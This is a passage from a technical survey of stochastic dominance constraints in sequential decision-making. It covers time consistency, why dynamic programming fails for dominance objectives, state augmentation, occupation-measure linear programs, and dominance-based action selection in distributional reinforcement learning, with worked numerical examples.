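Committing to the first plan gives the highest mean, but the plan covers only events in the agent's model. If something else happens, the agent has to solve the problem again and needs to know how much shortfall the constraint still allows.

*Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) makes the remaining allowance part of the agent's state. The agent can raise the allowance in some branches and lower it in others, as long as the changes average zero at each stage. At the end, the outcome must stay within the allowance in every scenario. In the example, the allowance of 2 becomes 4 at the choice point and 0 in the branch that pays 10. When the agent solves the problem again with an allowance of 4, it still chooses the gamble, so it keeps its plan.

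Their theorem covers limits on expected values when the random inputs are independent across stages and take finitely many values. A dominance constraint with a discrete benchmark is a set of such limits, one for each benchmark value, provided that the state also records past rewards. Each limit adds a state variable, so a benchmark with 100 values could require 100 extra variables. An earlier approach also restores consistency by using the whole probability distribution of the state as the state variable, but computing with it is usually impossible.

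Carpentier and colleagues illustrate the method with a dam. Its operator sells electricity over 12 periods and must finish with at least 10 units of water with probability 0.9. The method tracks the permitted chance of failure, which starts at 10%, and the operator can allocate it differently after wet and dry periods.

Fixing the Lagrange multiplier from the first problem does not have the same effect. At the choice point, gambling raises the mean by 0.5 and the shortfall below 8 by 2.5, so any multiplier below 0.2 favours the gamble. An agent with such a multiplier sticks to its plan to gamble, even if the user imposes a new limit that the gamble violates. Carpentier and colleagues call this approach inconsistent because a multiplier that enforces a limit in the first problem may not enforce it in a later one.

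*Stochastic dynamic optimization with discounted stochastic dominance constraints* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2008) also requires dominance under every discount sequence in a family, to account for when rewards arrive. Suppose the benchmark pays 4 now and 4 later, and a plan pays nothing now and 9 later. The plan passes without discounting, but it fails with a discount factor of 0.5, because it is then worth 4.5 and the benchmark is worth 6. It passes only for factors of at least 0.8, so a wide family prevents the agent from postponing rewards, even when waiting would raise the total.

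Discounting does not prevent the change of plan in the example. If all the payoffs arrive on the same date, a discount factor multiplies them by the same number, so the comparisons don't change. An agent could keep its plan by maximizing expected value under the random discount that supports the first solution, but that discount, like the implied utility function, comes from the original problem.

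### Imposing the constraint at every node

The opposite approach is to impose the constraint at later decision points from the outset, so that the first plan already allows for it. In the example, this rules out the gamble and lowers the mean by 0.25. It can also leave no feasible plan. If the only option at the choice point were a certain 5, the whole plan would satisfy the constraint at the start, with a shortfall of 1.5, but the shortfall at the choice point would be 3, and no plan would satisfy the constraint there.

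*On the time-consistent stochastic dominance risk averse measure for tactical supply chain planning* (Escudero, Monge and Romero Morales, 2017) applies the idea to a manufacturer's costs over up to nine periods. It represents the future as a tree in which each node is a possible history. At chosen nodes, it limits both the probability that the final cost exceeds a threshold and the expected excess, counting only scenarios that can still happen. An older version of the constraint applied one limit to all the scenarios in a period. Plans made with the older version often violated the node-level constraints by wide margins when both versions used the same limits.

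Across 12 test problems, the node-level limits changed the expected cost by between −2.3% and +46.5% compared with a plan that ignored risk. A constraint cannot lower the true minimum cost, so the negative figures must come from the approximate algorithm. The increases reflect the whole effect of limiting risk, not just the effect of consistency. Computing times rose to between one minute and seven hours, because the limits link scenarios that a solver could otherwise handle separately. The same group's earlier paper, *An SDP approach for multiperiod mixed 0–1 linear programming models*, reports that a commercial solver found no feasible solution for half of its test problems.

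The plans of Escudero and colleagues are not always time consistent, although their paper states that they are, whichever periods the user constrains. A problem solved again at a later node keeps only the limits from that node onward. Suppose the limit on the shortfall below 8 is 1 and applies only at the start. The first plan must then take the 6.5, but the problem solved at the choice point has no limit, so its solution is the gamble. Plans are time consistent only if meeting the later limits guarantees that the earlier ones are met, as it does when the same benchmark applies at every node.

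The benchmark can also vary from node to node. *Risk-averse sequential decision problems with time-consistent stochastic dominance constraints* (Dentcheva, Ye and Yi, 2022) constructs orderings that compare random sequences consistently at every stage, and focuses on second-order dominance imposed conditionally. *Relations between risk-averse models in extended two-stage stochastic optimization* (Dentcheva) connects such constraints to models that use utility functions, rank weights or coherent risk measures.

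If the constraint compares outcomes with the benchmark's distribution given the same history, the user has to specify how the benchmark's payoffs line up with the branches. Ordinary dominance never needed this information. In the example it decides the result:

| When the benchmark pays 0 | Benchmark at the choice point | Options that pass there |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the branch with the choice | 0 or 8, equal chance | gamble and 6.5 |
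| Equally often in both branches | 0 with probability 1/4, otherwise 8 | 6.5 |
| Only in the branch that pays 10 | 8 for certain | neither |

The benchmark's overall distribution is the same in all three rows. In the first row, the agent loses nothing by being consistent, because the gamble satisfies the constraint both at the start and at the choice point. In the last row, the benchmark's outcomes are bad exactly when the agent's are good, and no plan is feasible.

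### Changing the later criterion

Risk measures raise the same difficulty. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, explain that among coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution, only the mean and the worst case give the same value whether the agent applies them once or stage by stage. Measures based on exponential utility also have this property if we drop the requirement that doubling a position doubles its risk. CVaR at intermediate levels does not have it, and SSD compares CVaR at all of these levels.

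Even minimizing the worst-case cost does not guarantee that every optimal plan is consistent. In one of their examples, the agent learns whether its cost will be $x$ or $4x$ and then picks $x$ between 1 and 2. The worst-case cost is 4 as long as $x = 1$ in the expensive case, so a plan that sets $x = 2$ in the cheap case is still optimal at the start. The agent would abandon that plan on learning that its cost is $x$. Working backwards from the last stage avoids such plans.

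A nested risk measure is consistent in this backward sense by construction. It applies a measure such as CVaR to the last stage, then to the resulting values one stage earlier, and so on. Shapiro and Pichler compare this to buying insurance for each period separately and adding up the premiums.

A nested CVaR can be much stricter than a single CVaR. At level 0.5, the plan to gamble has a CVaR of 5 at the start, against 4 for the benchmark. Its nested CVaR is 0, because the worst half of the gamble is 0 and the worst half of the resulting "0 or 10" is also 0. If the agent learned everything at once, the nested value would be 5. The nested measure therefore depends on when the agent learns information as well as on the distribution of outcomes, so a constraint based on it is not a dominance constraint in the ordinary sense.

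Alternatively, the agent can adjust the CVaR level. The zeros make up the worst quarter of outcomes at the start and the worst half at the choice point, so the agent must switch to level 0.5 there to stay with a CVaR at level 0.25. Shapiro and Pichler describe such adjustments as accepting more risk after encouraging results and less after discouraging ones. In this example their formula does the opposite, since the choice point is the worse branch and level 0.5 is more lenient than 0.25.

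For almost any policy, Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, construct criteria for later stages under which that policy is time consistent. The main condition is that no alternative is better in practically every possible next state. Their criterion measures the difference between the policy and each alternative only in states where the policy does at least as well.

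The criterion that justifies the gamble in this way compares it with the 6.5 only in the case where the gamble pays 14, so the 6.5 comes out 7.5 worse. The criterion that justifies the 6.5 uses only the case where the gamble pays 0. Both plans can thus be made consistent. Shapiro and Li note that their criteria depend on the chosen policy as well as the distribution of outcomes. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a plan is sensible unless someone would accept the later criterion on its own merits.

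### Defect or intended effect?

A company that runs the agent in thousands of independent episodes has good reason to keep the first plan. Under that plan, about a quarter of the episodes end with 0, as under the benchmark, and the mean is 8.5 instead of 8.25. The company set its limit for the whole distribution, so an agent that reapplies the limit halfway through solves a different problem.

The argument against the first plan is that decisions should not depend on events that can no longer happen, a principle that Shapiro and Pichler discuss. At the choice point, the 10 is no longer possible, and the fact that it once was does not seem to justify a gamble. If each episode serves a different person, those who reach the choice point bear a risk that the benchmark would not allow them, in return for gains that went to other people.

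A constraint imposed only at the start also gives little protection in unlikely branches. If the outcome is at least 8 in every other branch, a branch with probability 1/4 or less can have any nonnegative outcome, because it adds at most 2 to the expected shortfall below 8.

Whether the inconsistency is a defect therefore depends on whom the constraint should protect. If it should limit results across many episodes, imposing it afresh at later stages is a mistake, and the remedy is to carry the remaining allowance forward. If it should protect whoever is affected at each stage, a constraint only at the start is the wrong one, and constraints are needed at every node even though they lower the mean.

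Errors in the agent's model are another reason to impose constraints at every node. Suppose the agent believes that the 10 has a probability of 3/4, when the true probability is 1/2. Its allowance at the choice point is then 8 instead of 4, which permits a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000. This long shot has a higher mean than the other options. If the agent chose it, the true shortfall at the start would be almost 4, twice the limit. With the same benchmark at every node, the long shot violates the constraint at the choice point, whatever the agent believes about the branch it did not reach.

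## Why dynamic programming fails for dominance objectives, and what replaces it

Dynamic programming solves a problem with many stages backwards, starting from the last decision. For an agent that maximizes its mean return, it uses the Bellman recursion. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the highest mean return from step $t$ onward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. Then

$$Q_t(s,a) = E[R_t(s,a)] + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_{t+1}(s',a'),$$

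where $R_t(s,a)$ is the reward and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. The agent fills in these numbers from the last step to the first and takes the action with the highest one in each state. The work grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

### Passing distributions backwards

A dominance constraint needs the whole distribution of the return. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the distributional Bellman equation supplies it:

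$$Z_t(s,a) \overset{d}{=} R_t(s,a) + Z_{t+1}\big(S', \pi_{t+1}(S')\big).$$

Here $Z_t(s,a)$ is the random return from step $t$ onward, $S'$ is the random next state, and $\overset{d}{=}$ means both sides have the same distribution. To compute the left side, we mix the return distributions of the possible next states according to their probabilities and add the reward. With discounting, we first multiply the later return by $\gamma$.

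This step preserves dominance. Suppose a new continuation gives a return that dominates the old one in every next state. For a given reward $r$ and next state, the total falls short of $\eta$ by as much as the later return falls short of $\eta - r$, so the total's expected shortfall is no larger under the new continuation. Averaging over rewards and next states preserves this inequality. The same argument covers first-order dominance if the probability of falling short replaces the expected shortfall. An agent can therefore discard any dominated continuation without lowering its best achievable mean or making the constraint harder to meet.

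With two possible rewards per step, the number of possible returns can double at each step, so algorithms often keep only $N$ quantiles instead of the exact distribution. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) proves that after $H$ steps, with rewards in a range of length $\Delta$, the transport distance between the true and approximate distributions is at most $H^2\Delta/(2N)$. The same bound holds for the error in the expected shortfall at any threshold. With 70 steps, rewards of 0 or 1, and 1,000 quantiles, the bound is 2.45, and the actual error in the paper's test was about half that.

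So the recursion can evaluate a policy, but it breaks down at the maximization because often no action dominates the others. For example, neither 2 for certain nor an even chance of 0 or 6 dominates the other. Keeping every undominated distribution would be correct, but the lists can grow quickly. A state that leads to 20 others, each with two such options, has up to $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations to compare.

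### The right action depends on past rewards

Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability. It then always reaches the same state, where it can take a guaranteed 2 or gamble on 0 or 6 with equal probability. The agent maximizes its mean return under the constraint that its return dominates a guaranteed return of 2. Under either order of dominance, its return must always be at least 2.

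| Policy | Possible returns | Mean | Meets the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 2 | 2, 6 | 4 | yes |
| Gamble only after 4 | 2, 4, 10 | 4.5 | yes |
| Gamble only after 0 | 0, 6 | 4.5 | no |
| Always gamble | 0, 4, 6, 10 | 5 | no |

The best policy gambles only after receiving 4. An agent that does not remember its first reward cannot follow this policy. If it gambles with any positive probability, it sometimes ends with 0, so it must always take the 2, which gives it a mean of 4.

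An agent that maximizes only the mean does not need this memory, because adding 4 to both options leaves the difference between their means unchanged. Under the constraint, the past reward changes how much more the agent needs, from at least 2 after a reward of 0 to nothing after a reward of 4. The time inconsistency described in the previous section is a separate problem and does not arise when the benchmark is a fixed amount.

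### Only linear and exponential utilities survive

Marthe and colleagues determined exactly which criteria the recursion can optimize. They consider a finite number of steps without discounting, and criteria that change continuously with the distribution, as measured by transport distance. The recursion finds an optimal policy in every decision process only if the criterion ranks returns in the same way as their mean or as an exponential utility,

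$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \log E\big[e^{\lambda Z}\big], \qquad \lambda \ne 0.$$

Negative values of $\lambda$ express risk aversion and positive values express risk seeking.

The proof starts from two small decision processes. In one, the agent reaches a choice between two gambles with some probability and otherwise receives an unrelated outcome. The recursion ranks the gambles the same way regardless of that outcome, so mixing both gambles with the same third outcome must never reverse their ranking. This requirement is the independence axiom of expected utility theory. A continuous criterion that satisfies it ranks returns by the mean of some utility function $f$.

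In the other process, the agent receives a reward $x$ before its choice. The recursion ignores rewards already received, so adding $x$ to both gambles must not reverse their ranking either. Let $\phi(h)$ be the certain amount that is as good as an even chance of 0 or $h$. It must remain equally good after the addition of $x$, so

$$f\big(x + \phi(h)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2} f(x+h) \qquad \text{for every } x.$$

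Differentiating twice with respect to $h$, setting $h = 0$, and using $\phi(0) = 0$ and $\phi'(0) = \tfrac12$ gives

$$f''(x) = 4\phi''(0)\, f'(x).$$

The solutions are straight lines if $\phi''(0) = 0$; otherwise, they are exponential functions plus a constant. Exponentials work because $e^{\lambda(x+Z)} = e^{\lambda x} e^{\lambda Z}$, so a past reward multiplies the value of every option by the same factor.

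The utility functions that second-order constraints imply usually have neither shape. In the example, the best policy maximizes the expected value of $v(t) = t - 2(2-t)_+$. After 0, the certain 2 gives a utility of 2 and the gamble an expected utility of 1, so the policy takes the 2. After 4, the certain option gives 6 and the gamble 7, so the policy gambles. An agent with the utility function $-e^{-\alpha t}$ takes the 2 in both cases if $\alpha$ is above about 0.24, and gambles in both if $\alpha$ is lower. No value of $\alpha$ yields the best policy, which has a mean of 4.5, except the threshold itself, where the agent is indifferent between the two options.

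As long as the agent chooses actions based only on the return still to come, storing the whole return distribution does not let it optimize any more objectives exactly than ordinary dynamic programming can. The theorem already covers distributional methods. Quantiles lack the continuity that the theorem requires, but the recursion still can't optimize them because they violate the independence property. With discounting, the recursion can't optimize exponential utilities either, unless the agent changes $\lambda$ from step to step.

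Some learning algorithms choose the action with the best CVaR at every step. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proved that this does not in general optimize the CVaR of the whole return. In the paper's example, an agent whose criterion is the average of the worst tenth of outcomes chooses twice between losing 5 for certain and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise.

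At the second choice, the gamble's worst tenth is −10, so the agent prefers to lose 5. Given that later choice, gambling first would end in −15 a tenth of the time, so the agent loses 5 at the first choice too. It ends with −10 for certain. If it gambled both times, it would receive 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. The worst tenth of these outcomes averages

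$$\frac{0.01 \times (-20) + 0.09 \times 90}{0.1} = 79.$$

(Zhou and colleagues print 7.9, which omits the division by 0.1.) The step-by-step rule thus loses 89 units of the quantity it is supposed to maximize. To fix this, Zhou and colleagues propose a policy that depends on the whole history, but the number of possible histories multiplies with each step.

### Adding past rewards to the state

The agent can usually replace the history with one number, its accumulated reward. Bäuerle and Ott used this idea in 2011 to optimize CVaR, and Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extended it to a much wider class of objectives. They add to the state a "stock" $c_t$, which starts at a value chosen by the user and changes according to

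$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}.$$

If the agent still has to make up 2 units and the discount factor is 0.5, it will need 4 units of reward one step later, because each unit will count half as much. Dividing by $\gamma$ makes this adjustment, so the stock plus the future return is always a known multiple of the starting stock plus the whole return.

In the example without discounting, we can start the stock at −2, so that it measures how far the agent is above or below its target. Suppose the agent maximizes the mean of $f(x) = x - 2(-x)_+$, where $x$ is its final stock. When it has to choose, it takes the certain 2 if its stock is −2 and gambles if its stock is 2. Dynamic programming on the enlarged state therefore finds the best policy.

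For a finite number of steps, Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that the method works in general exactly when the objective meets two conditions:

- **Mixing:** if one return distribution scores at least as high as another from every starting state, it also does so when the starting state is random.
- **Scaling:** multiplying all outcomes by $\gamma$ never reverses a ranking.

For infinite-horizon discounted problems, the guarantee also requires that the objective change by at most a constant times the transport distance. Whether this condition is necessary is an open question.

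Every expected utility satisfies the mixing condition, and the scaling condition holds trivially when $\gamma = 1$. The method can therefore optimize any expected utility over finitely many undiscounted steps, including those that a dominance constraint implies. With discounting, a utility function with kinks at several thresholds fails the scaling condition, because scaling moves outcomes across the kinks. Using a separate stock for each threshold $\eta_j$, starting at $-\eta_j$, fixes this because the penalty $-(\eta_j - t)_+$ then always has its kink at a stock of zero. These stocks differ only by amounts that depend on the time step, so one stock and a clock contain the same information.

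Dominance itself is harder to use as the objective. A plan can be scored 1 if its return dominates the benchmark and 0 otherwise. For a fixed benchmark of 2, the score is 1 exactly when the final stock is never negative. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that this objective satisfies the mixing condition, although it is not an expected utility. The condition fails for a random benchmark, because two options at a later choice can both score 0 even though only one of them lets the whole plan dominate the benchmark once the other branches are included.

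For a random benchmark, then, the agent would maximize the mean plus the implied utility, which requires knowing the Lagrange multipliers. Even with the right multipliers, dynamic programming may not find the best policy. Suppose the benchmark in the example pays 0 with probability 1/8 and 2 otherwise. Its expected shortfall below 2 is 0.25. If the agent gambles half the time after 0 and always after 4, its shortfall is also 0.25 and its mean is 4.75. The multiplier that supports this policy is 1, which makes gambling and taking the 2 equally good after 0, so dynamic programming doesn't determine how often to gamble there. If the agent always gambles after 0, it violates the constraint, and if it never does, its mean is only 4.5. Ávila Pires and colleagues list methods for constrained problems among their open questions.

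They tested the enlarged state with a neural-network agent, DηN, on a 4-by-4 grid where one cell gives a reward of 2 and another gives a reward of −1. They set the starting stock to the negative of the target return, which let a single trained agent aim for different targets. Its average error was at most 0.15 for each of eight targets between −8 and 7.

A second grid experiment was closer to a constrained problem. The agent had to finish quickly, with a penalty of 50 for each unit by which its return fell below a target. For a target of −7, the best route takes three steps, and the agent took 3.4 on average. Raising the penalty to 500 should have made little difference, but the average rose to 6.0. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute this to the larger penalty magnifying small errors in the estimated returns. This could be a serious problem for dominance constraints, since their multipliers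 can reach the thousands when the prizes are large.

In the video game Pong, the average error was between 0.14 and 0.29 for targets from −4 to 2, but the agent averaged only 2.26 when aiming for 4. These results required adding copies of recorded play with altered stocks, because the agent would otherwise have seen too few combinations of game situation and past reward.

### Making the distribution the state

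A more general repair treats the whole distribution as the state. Let $\mu_t$ be the joint distribution of the agent's ordinary state and accumulated reward at step $t$. The decision at each step is a rule $d$ that specifies what the agent will do in every situation it might be in. The current distribution and the rule completely determine the next distribution, which we write as $T_d(\mu_t)$, so this "lifted" problem contains no randomness. Its recursion is

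$$V_t(\mu) = \max_d V_{t+1}\big(T_d(\mu)\big).$$

At the end, $V$ equals the mean return if the return dominates the benchmark, and minus infinity if it does not.

In the example, the lifted state just before the choice is "0 or 4 with equal chance", and the rule gives a probability of gambling for each amount. The recursion can therefore compare whole plans and trade a shortfall in one branch against a surplus in another. It requires no multipliers, finds the gambling probabilities when the agent must randomize, and works for both orders of dominance.

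The difficulty is the number of distributions. Even with only ten combinations of state and accumulated reward, and probabilities rounded to the nearest percent, there are about 4 trillion possible lifted states.

### A linear program for the reward per period

Haskell and Jain (2018), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, avoid the recursion by changing both the variables and the constraint. Their agent acts forever and maximizes its average reward. Let $x(s,a)$ be the long-run share of periods in which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. These shares form an occupation measure. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, the problem is

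$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x(j,a) = \sum_{s,a} P(j \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \;\text{ for every state } j, \qquad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1,$$

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\big(\eta - z(s,a)\big)_+ \le E[(\eta - Y)_+] \;\text{ for every benchmark value } \eta.$$

The equation for each state $j$ requires the agent to enter $j$ as often as it occupies $j$. The dominance constraint applies to a reward $z$, which may differ from the reward $r$ in the objective. Solving the program gives a policy that chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)$ divided by the share of periods the agent spends in $s$.

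The program is linear because it constrains the long-run distribution of the single-period reward, not the distribution of the total return. The shortfall $(\eta - z(s,a))_+$ does not depend on the policy, so the user can calculate it in advance. The policy determines only the shares $x(s,a)$ that weight these shortfalls. The shortfall of a total cannot be split up this way. With two rewards, $(\eta - r_1 - r_2)_+$ depends on which values of $r_1$ and $r_2$ occur together, and the shares do not record that.

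Suppose that in every period an agent can take 2 or gamble on 0 or 6 with equal odds, and the per-period benchmark gives 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 otherwise. The gamble's average shortfall below 2 is 1, so an agent that gambles in a share $x$ of periods has an expected shortfall of $x$. The dominance constraint caps this at the benchmark's shortfall, 0.5. The mean reward is $2 + x$, so the agent maximizes it by gambling half the time, for an average of 2.5.

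The dual again contains a utility function $u$. In the optimality equation it appears as a price on the constrained reward:

$$\beta + h(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + u\big(z(s,a)\big) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') \Big\}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the average reward per period, including the term $u(z(s,a))$, and $h(s)$ is the advantage of starting in state $s$. Apart from that term, this is the usual Bellman equation for average rewards, and it holds in every state that the optimal policy visits in the long run. Memory is unnecessary because $u$ applies to each period's reward separately. In the example, $u(t) = -(2-t)_+$ makes both actions worth 2, so $\beta = 2$. Subtracting the benchmark's expected utility of −0.5 gives the optimal average of 2.5.

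If the state space is too large for the exact program, Haskell and Jain suggest approximating $h$ and $u$ by weighted sums of simple functions and imposing the dual's inequalities only at sampled state–action pairs. According to a bound they cite, an approximation with 50 weights requires about 143,000 samples to ensure, with 95% confidence, that any solution violates at most 1% of the inequalities.

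### Why a limit per period does not control the total

One agent receives 0 and 4 in alternate periods, and another tosses a coin once and then receives either 0 forever or 4 forever. For both, the reward in a randomly chosen period is 0 or 4 with equal probability, so either both agents satisfy Haskell and Jain's constraint or neither does. Over ten periods, the first agent always receives 20 in total, while the second receives 0 or 40. If the ten-period total must dominate a guaranteed total of 10, the first agent meets the requirement and the second does not.

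The per-period constraint can also be too strict. Suppose the two-period problem whose first reward is 0 or 4 repeats forever, and each period's reward must dominate a sure reward of 1. No policy satisfies this constraint, because the first reward is often 0. Yet gambling only after a first reward of 4 guarantees a total of at least 2 in every two-period round.

Haskell and Jain describe their discounted version as a constraint on the distribution of the discounted total reward, but the formula adds up each period's discounted shortfall and compares the sum with the benchmark's shortfall for a single period. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights on the periods add up to 100. An agent whose reward had the benchmark's distribution in every period would therefore have a sum 100 times the limit wherever the benchmark's shortfall is positive. Multiplying the sum by 0.01 corrects the scale,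 but the constraint still applies to the rewards in each period, not to their discounted total.

A linear program can constrain the total if the state includes the time step and the accumulated reward. The probability of each final total is then a sum of the program's variables, so its expected shortfall is linear in them. In the original example, let $q_0$ be the probability that the agent first receives 0 and then gambles, and let $q_4$ be the corresponding probability for 4. The program reduces to

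$$\max \; 4 + q_0 + q_4 \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_0 \le E[(2-Y)_+], \qquad 0 \le q_0, q_4 \le \tfrac12.$$

When the benchmark pays 2 for certain, the solution is $q_0 = 0$ and $q_4 = 0.5$, with a mean of 4.5. For the benchmark that pays 0 with probability 1/8, $q_0$ rises to 0.25 and the mean to 4.75, so the program also finds the odds that dynamic programming could not find.

First-order constraints are linear here too, because the probability that the total falls below a threshold is a sum of the program's variables. Unlike in the portfolio problems discussed earlier, they need no binary variables, because the agent can randomize between actions.

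Constraining the total reward can require a much larger program than constraining the reward in each period. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the per-period program has 10,000 variables. Constraining the total over 100 steps, with whole-number rewards from 0 to 10, can take about 500 million.

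## Choosing actions by dominance in distributional reinforcement learning

A linear program with 500 million variables is impractical for most tasks. Distributional reinforcement learning instead estimates each action's return distribution from experience, so an agent can look for an action that dominates the others in its current state. Martin, Lyskawinski and colleagues proposed a rule for doing this in *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Later methods apply dominance to whole policies or to learned rewards.

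### A rule that only breaks ties

The agent represents each action's return by $N$ equally likely values, called particles. It sorts each action's particles and compares the running sums across actions, as in the partial-sums test described earlier. If one action's sums are all at least as high as those of every other action, the agent takes it. If no action qualifies, the agent picks at random among the actions with the highest mean.

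| Action | Particles | Running sums | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 3 |
| Coin toss | 0, 0, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 6, 12 | 3 |
| Long shot | 0, 0, 0, 13 | 0, 0, 0, 13 | 3.25 |

If only the first two actions are available, the agent takes the safe one. With all three, no action dominates both of the others, so the agent takes the action with the highest mean, which is the long shot.

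An action that dominates all the others must also have the highest mean. The agent therefore always takes an action with the highest estimated mean, and the dominance rule matters only when several actions tie. Exact ties between estimated means are rare, but Martin and colleagues point out that ties become common when means have finite precision or are compared within a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, for example, the agent could choose an action with a less variable return if its expected return is at most 0.01 below the highest.

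The number of particles also limits what the agent can compare. With 16 particles, the usual form of quantile regression estimates quantiles at levels from 1/32 to 31/32. For a 1-in-1,000 chance of 6,000, all of these quantiles are 0, so the agent would value the gamble at 0 and refuse it. It would miss a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster for the same reason.

### Fewer falls from the cliff

Martin and colleagues tested the rule on a modified version of cliff walking, a standard task in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and loses 100 if it falls. They set the rewards so that a long route along the top row and a short route along the bottom row had the same expected total reward. Rewards were fixed on the top row and varied very slightly around −1 on the bottom row. The agents used 16 particles per action, and the results cover 50 trials.

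The agent with the dominance rule usually took the top route. An agent that maximized the mean, apart from occasional random moves, took the bottom one. Agents that maximized CVaR at levels of 0.05, 0.25 or 0.45 explored for longer and fell significantly more often during training than the dominance agent. Martin and colleagues attribute this to the dominance rule's use of many risk levels instead of one. But the rule also limited the agent to actions that maximized the estimated mean, which already accounts for falls, while the CVaR agents often chose other actions. Part of the dominance agent's advantage may therefore have come from maximizing the mean.

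The agent used the dominance rule only to choose actions while gathering data. Its updates used the mean-maximizing action in the next state, and the policy it learned also maximized the mean. The return distributions it compared therefore did not account for its use of dominance to break later ties.

Ties can disrupt these updates too. *ES-C51* (2025) explains that in C51, an early distributional algorithm, the preferred action can keep switching when two actions have equal means but different variances, and the estimates for earlier states then change with it. *ES-C51* averages over the next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one, instead of using only the action with the highest mean.

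When two actions have the same mean, the dominating one cannot have the higher variance, so the agent needs accurate estimates of the mean and variance. To estimate them, Martin and colleagues developed a regression method that moves the particles toward their Bellman targets and penalizes large changes in the whole distribution. In 100 trials on a mixture of normal distributions, it estimated the first two moments no better than quantile regression did. The two methods also achieved similar returns on three control tasks, although the new one learned fastest on the cliff grid. The dominance rule therefore works with standard quantile regression.

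### Improving on the current policy at every threshold

Since dominance leaves many pairs of policies unranked, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectations*, a paper first posted in 2024, replace the yes-or-no comparison with a number. For second-order dominance it is

$$\Omega(X, Y) = \max_{\eta \in [a,b]} \Big( E[(\eta - X)_+] - E[(\eta - Y)_+] \Big).$$

This is the largest excess shortfall of $X$ over $Y$. Earlier methods used it as a penalty against a fixed benchmark, but here it can also be negative. A value of −0.1 means that the expected shortfall of $X$ is at least 0.1 smaller than that of $Y$ at every threshold in the interval.

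A policy that dominates all others rarely exists, so the algorithm looks for one that no other policy improves on by more than $\varepsilon$ at every threshold. It uses its best policy so far as the benchmark:

1. Take the current policy as the reference and a copy of it as the candidate.
2. Sample returns from both, and find the threshold at which the candidate's shortfall compares worst with the reference's.
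3. Adjust the candidate slightly to reduce its expected shortfall below that threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimated $\Omega$ is at most $-\varepsilon/2$, then make the candidate the new reference. If this takes too many steps, stop and return the old reference.

Step 2 requires little more than sorting the samples. Cen and colleagues take this shortcut from Dai and colleagues' light-SD algorithm. In reinforcement learning, step 3 slightly changes REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the episode's return. The new version makes them less likely in proportion to the return's shortfall below the threshold. It uses the returns of whole episodes, so it avoids the Bellman maximization that fails for dominance objectives. The agent may still need its accumulated reward as part of the state.

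Cen and colleagues proved that for second-order dominance the algorithm finds such a solution, with high probability, in a number of steps that grows roughly like $1/\varepsilon^2$. This is the usual rate for minimizing a convex function with kinks. The reference can change only a limited number of times because each change lowers the shortfall at every threshold by at least $\varepsilon/4$, and a shortfall cannot be negative. The theorem assumes that outcomes are concave in the parameters, which holds for portfolios but generally not for neural networks or policies.

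### The choice hidden in the interval

The result depends on the interval $[a, b]$. Suppose the agent can only choose between 4 for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of 6,000.

| Interval | $\Omega$(certain 4, long shot) | $\Omega$(long shot, certain 4) | Options that count as optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[1, 100]$ | −0.999 | 3.996 | certain 4 |
| $[1, 6{,}000]$ | 2 | 3.996 | both |
| $[0, 100]$ | 0 | 3.996 | both |

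With the interval $[1, 100]$, the certain 4 is better at every threshold because no threshold lies above 100, so a prize of 6,000 counts for no more than a prize of 100. Once the upper end $b$ reaches 4,000, neither option is better at every threshold. Both then count as optimal, and the algorithm returns whichever one it started with. The protection against the long shot therefore comes from the upper end of the interval.

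In the third row, neither option ever returns less than 0, so neither can improve on the other at that threshold. This is the same problem that strict feasibility had earlier. Any policy that never returns less than $a$ therefore counts as optimal, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee about it. The user must set $a$ above the worst return of any policy that the algorithm should be able to replace, which again weakens the protection against rare large losses.

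Raising $b$ beyond the largest possible outcome does not affect second-order comparisons, but it can change the higher-order comparisons that the framework of Cen and colleagues also allows. Third-order dominance compares mean squared shortfalls. At a threshold $\eta$ above all the outcomes, the mean squared shortfall equals $(\eta - \text{mean})^2$ plus the variance, so a higher threshold gives the mean more weight relative to the variance. For example, a certain outcome of 1 dominates an even chance of 0 or 2.1 in the third order on $[0, 10]$ but not on $[0, 20]$, although both intervals contain every outcome.

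*The reference interval in higher-order stochastic dominance* (2024) describes two analysts who disagree about which investment dominates because one uses returns up to 1,000% and the other uses returns up to 2,000%. According to *A Characterization of the n-th Degree Bounded Stochastic Dominance* (2022), choosing the reference interval for orders above two amounts to assuming particular attitudes to risk, which need an economic or behavioural justification.

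### Tests on images, a cliff and portfolios

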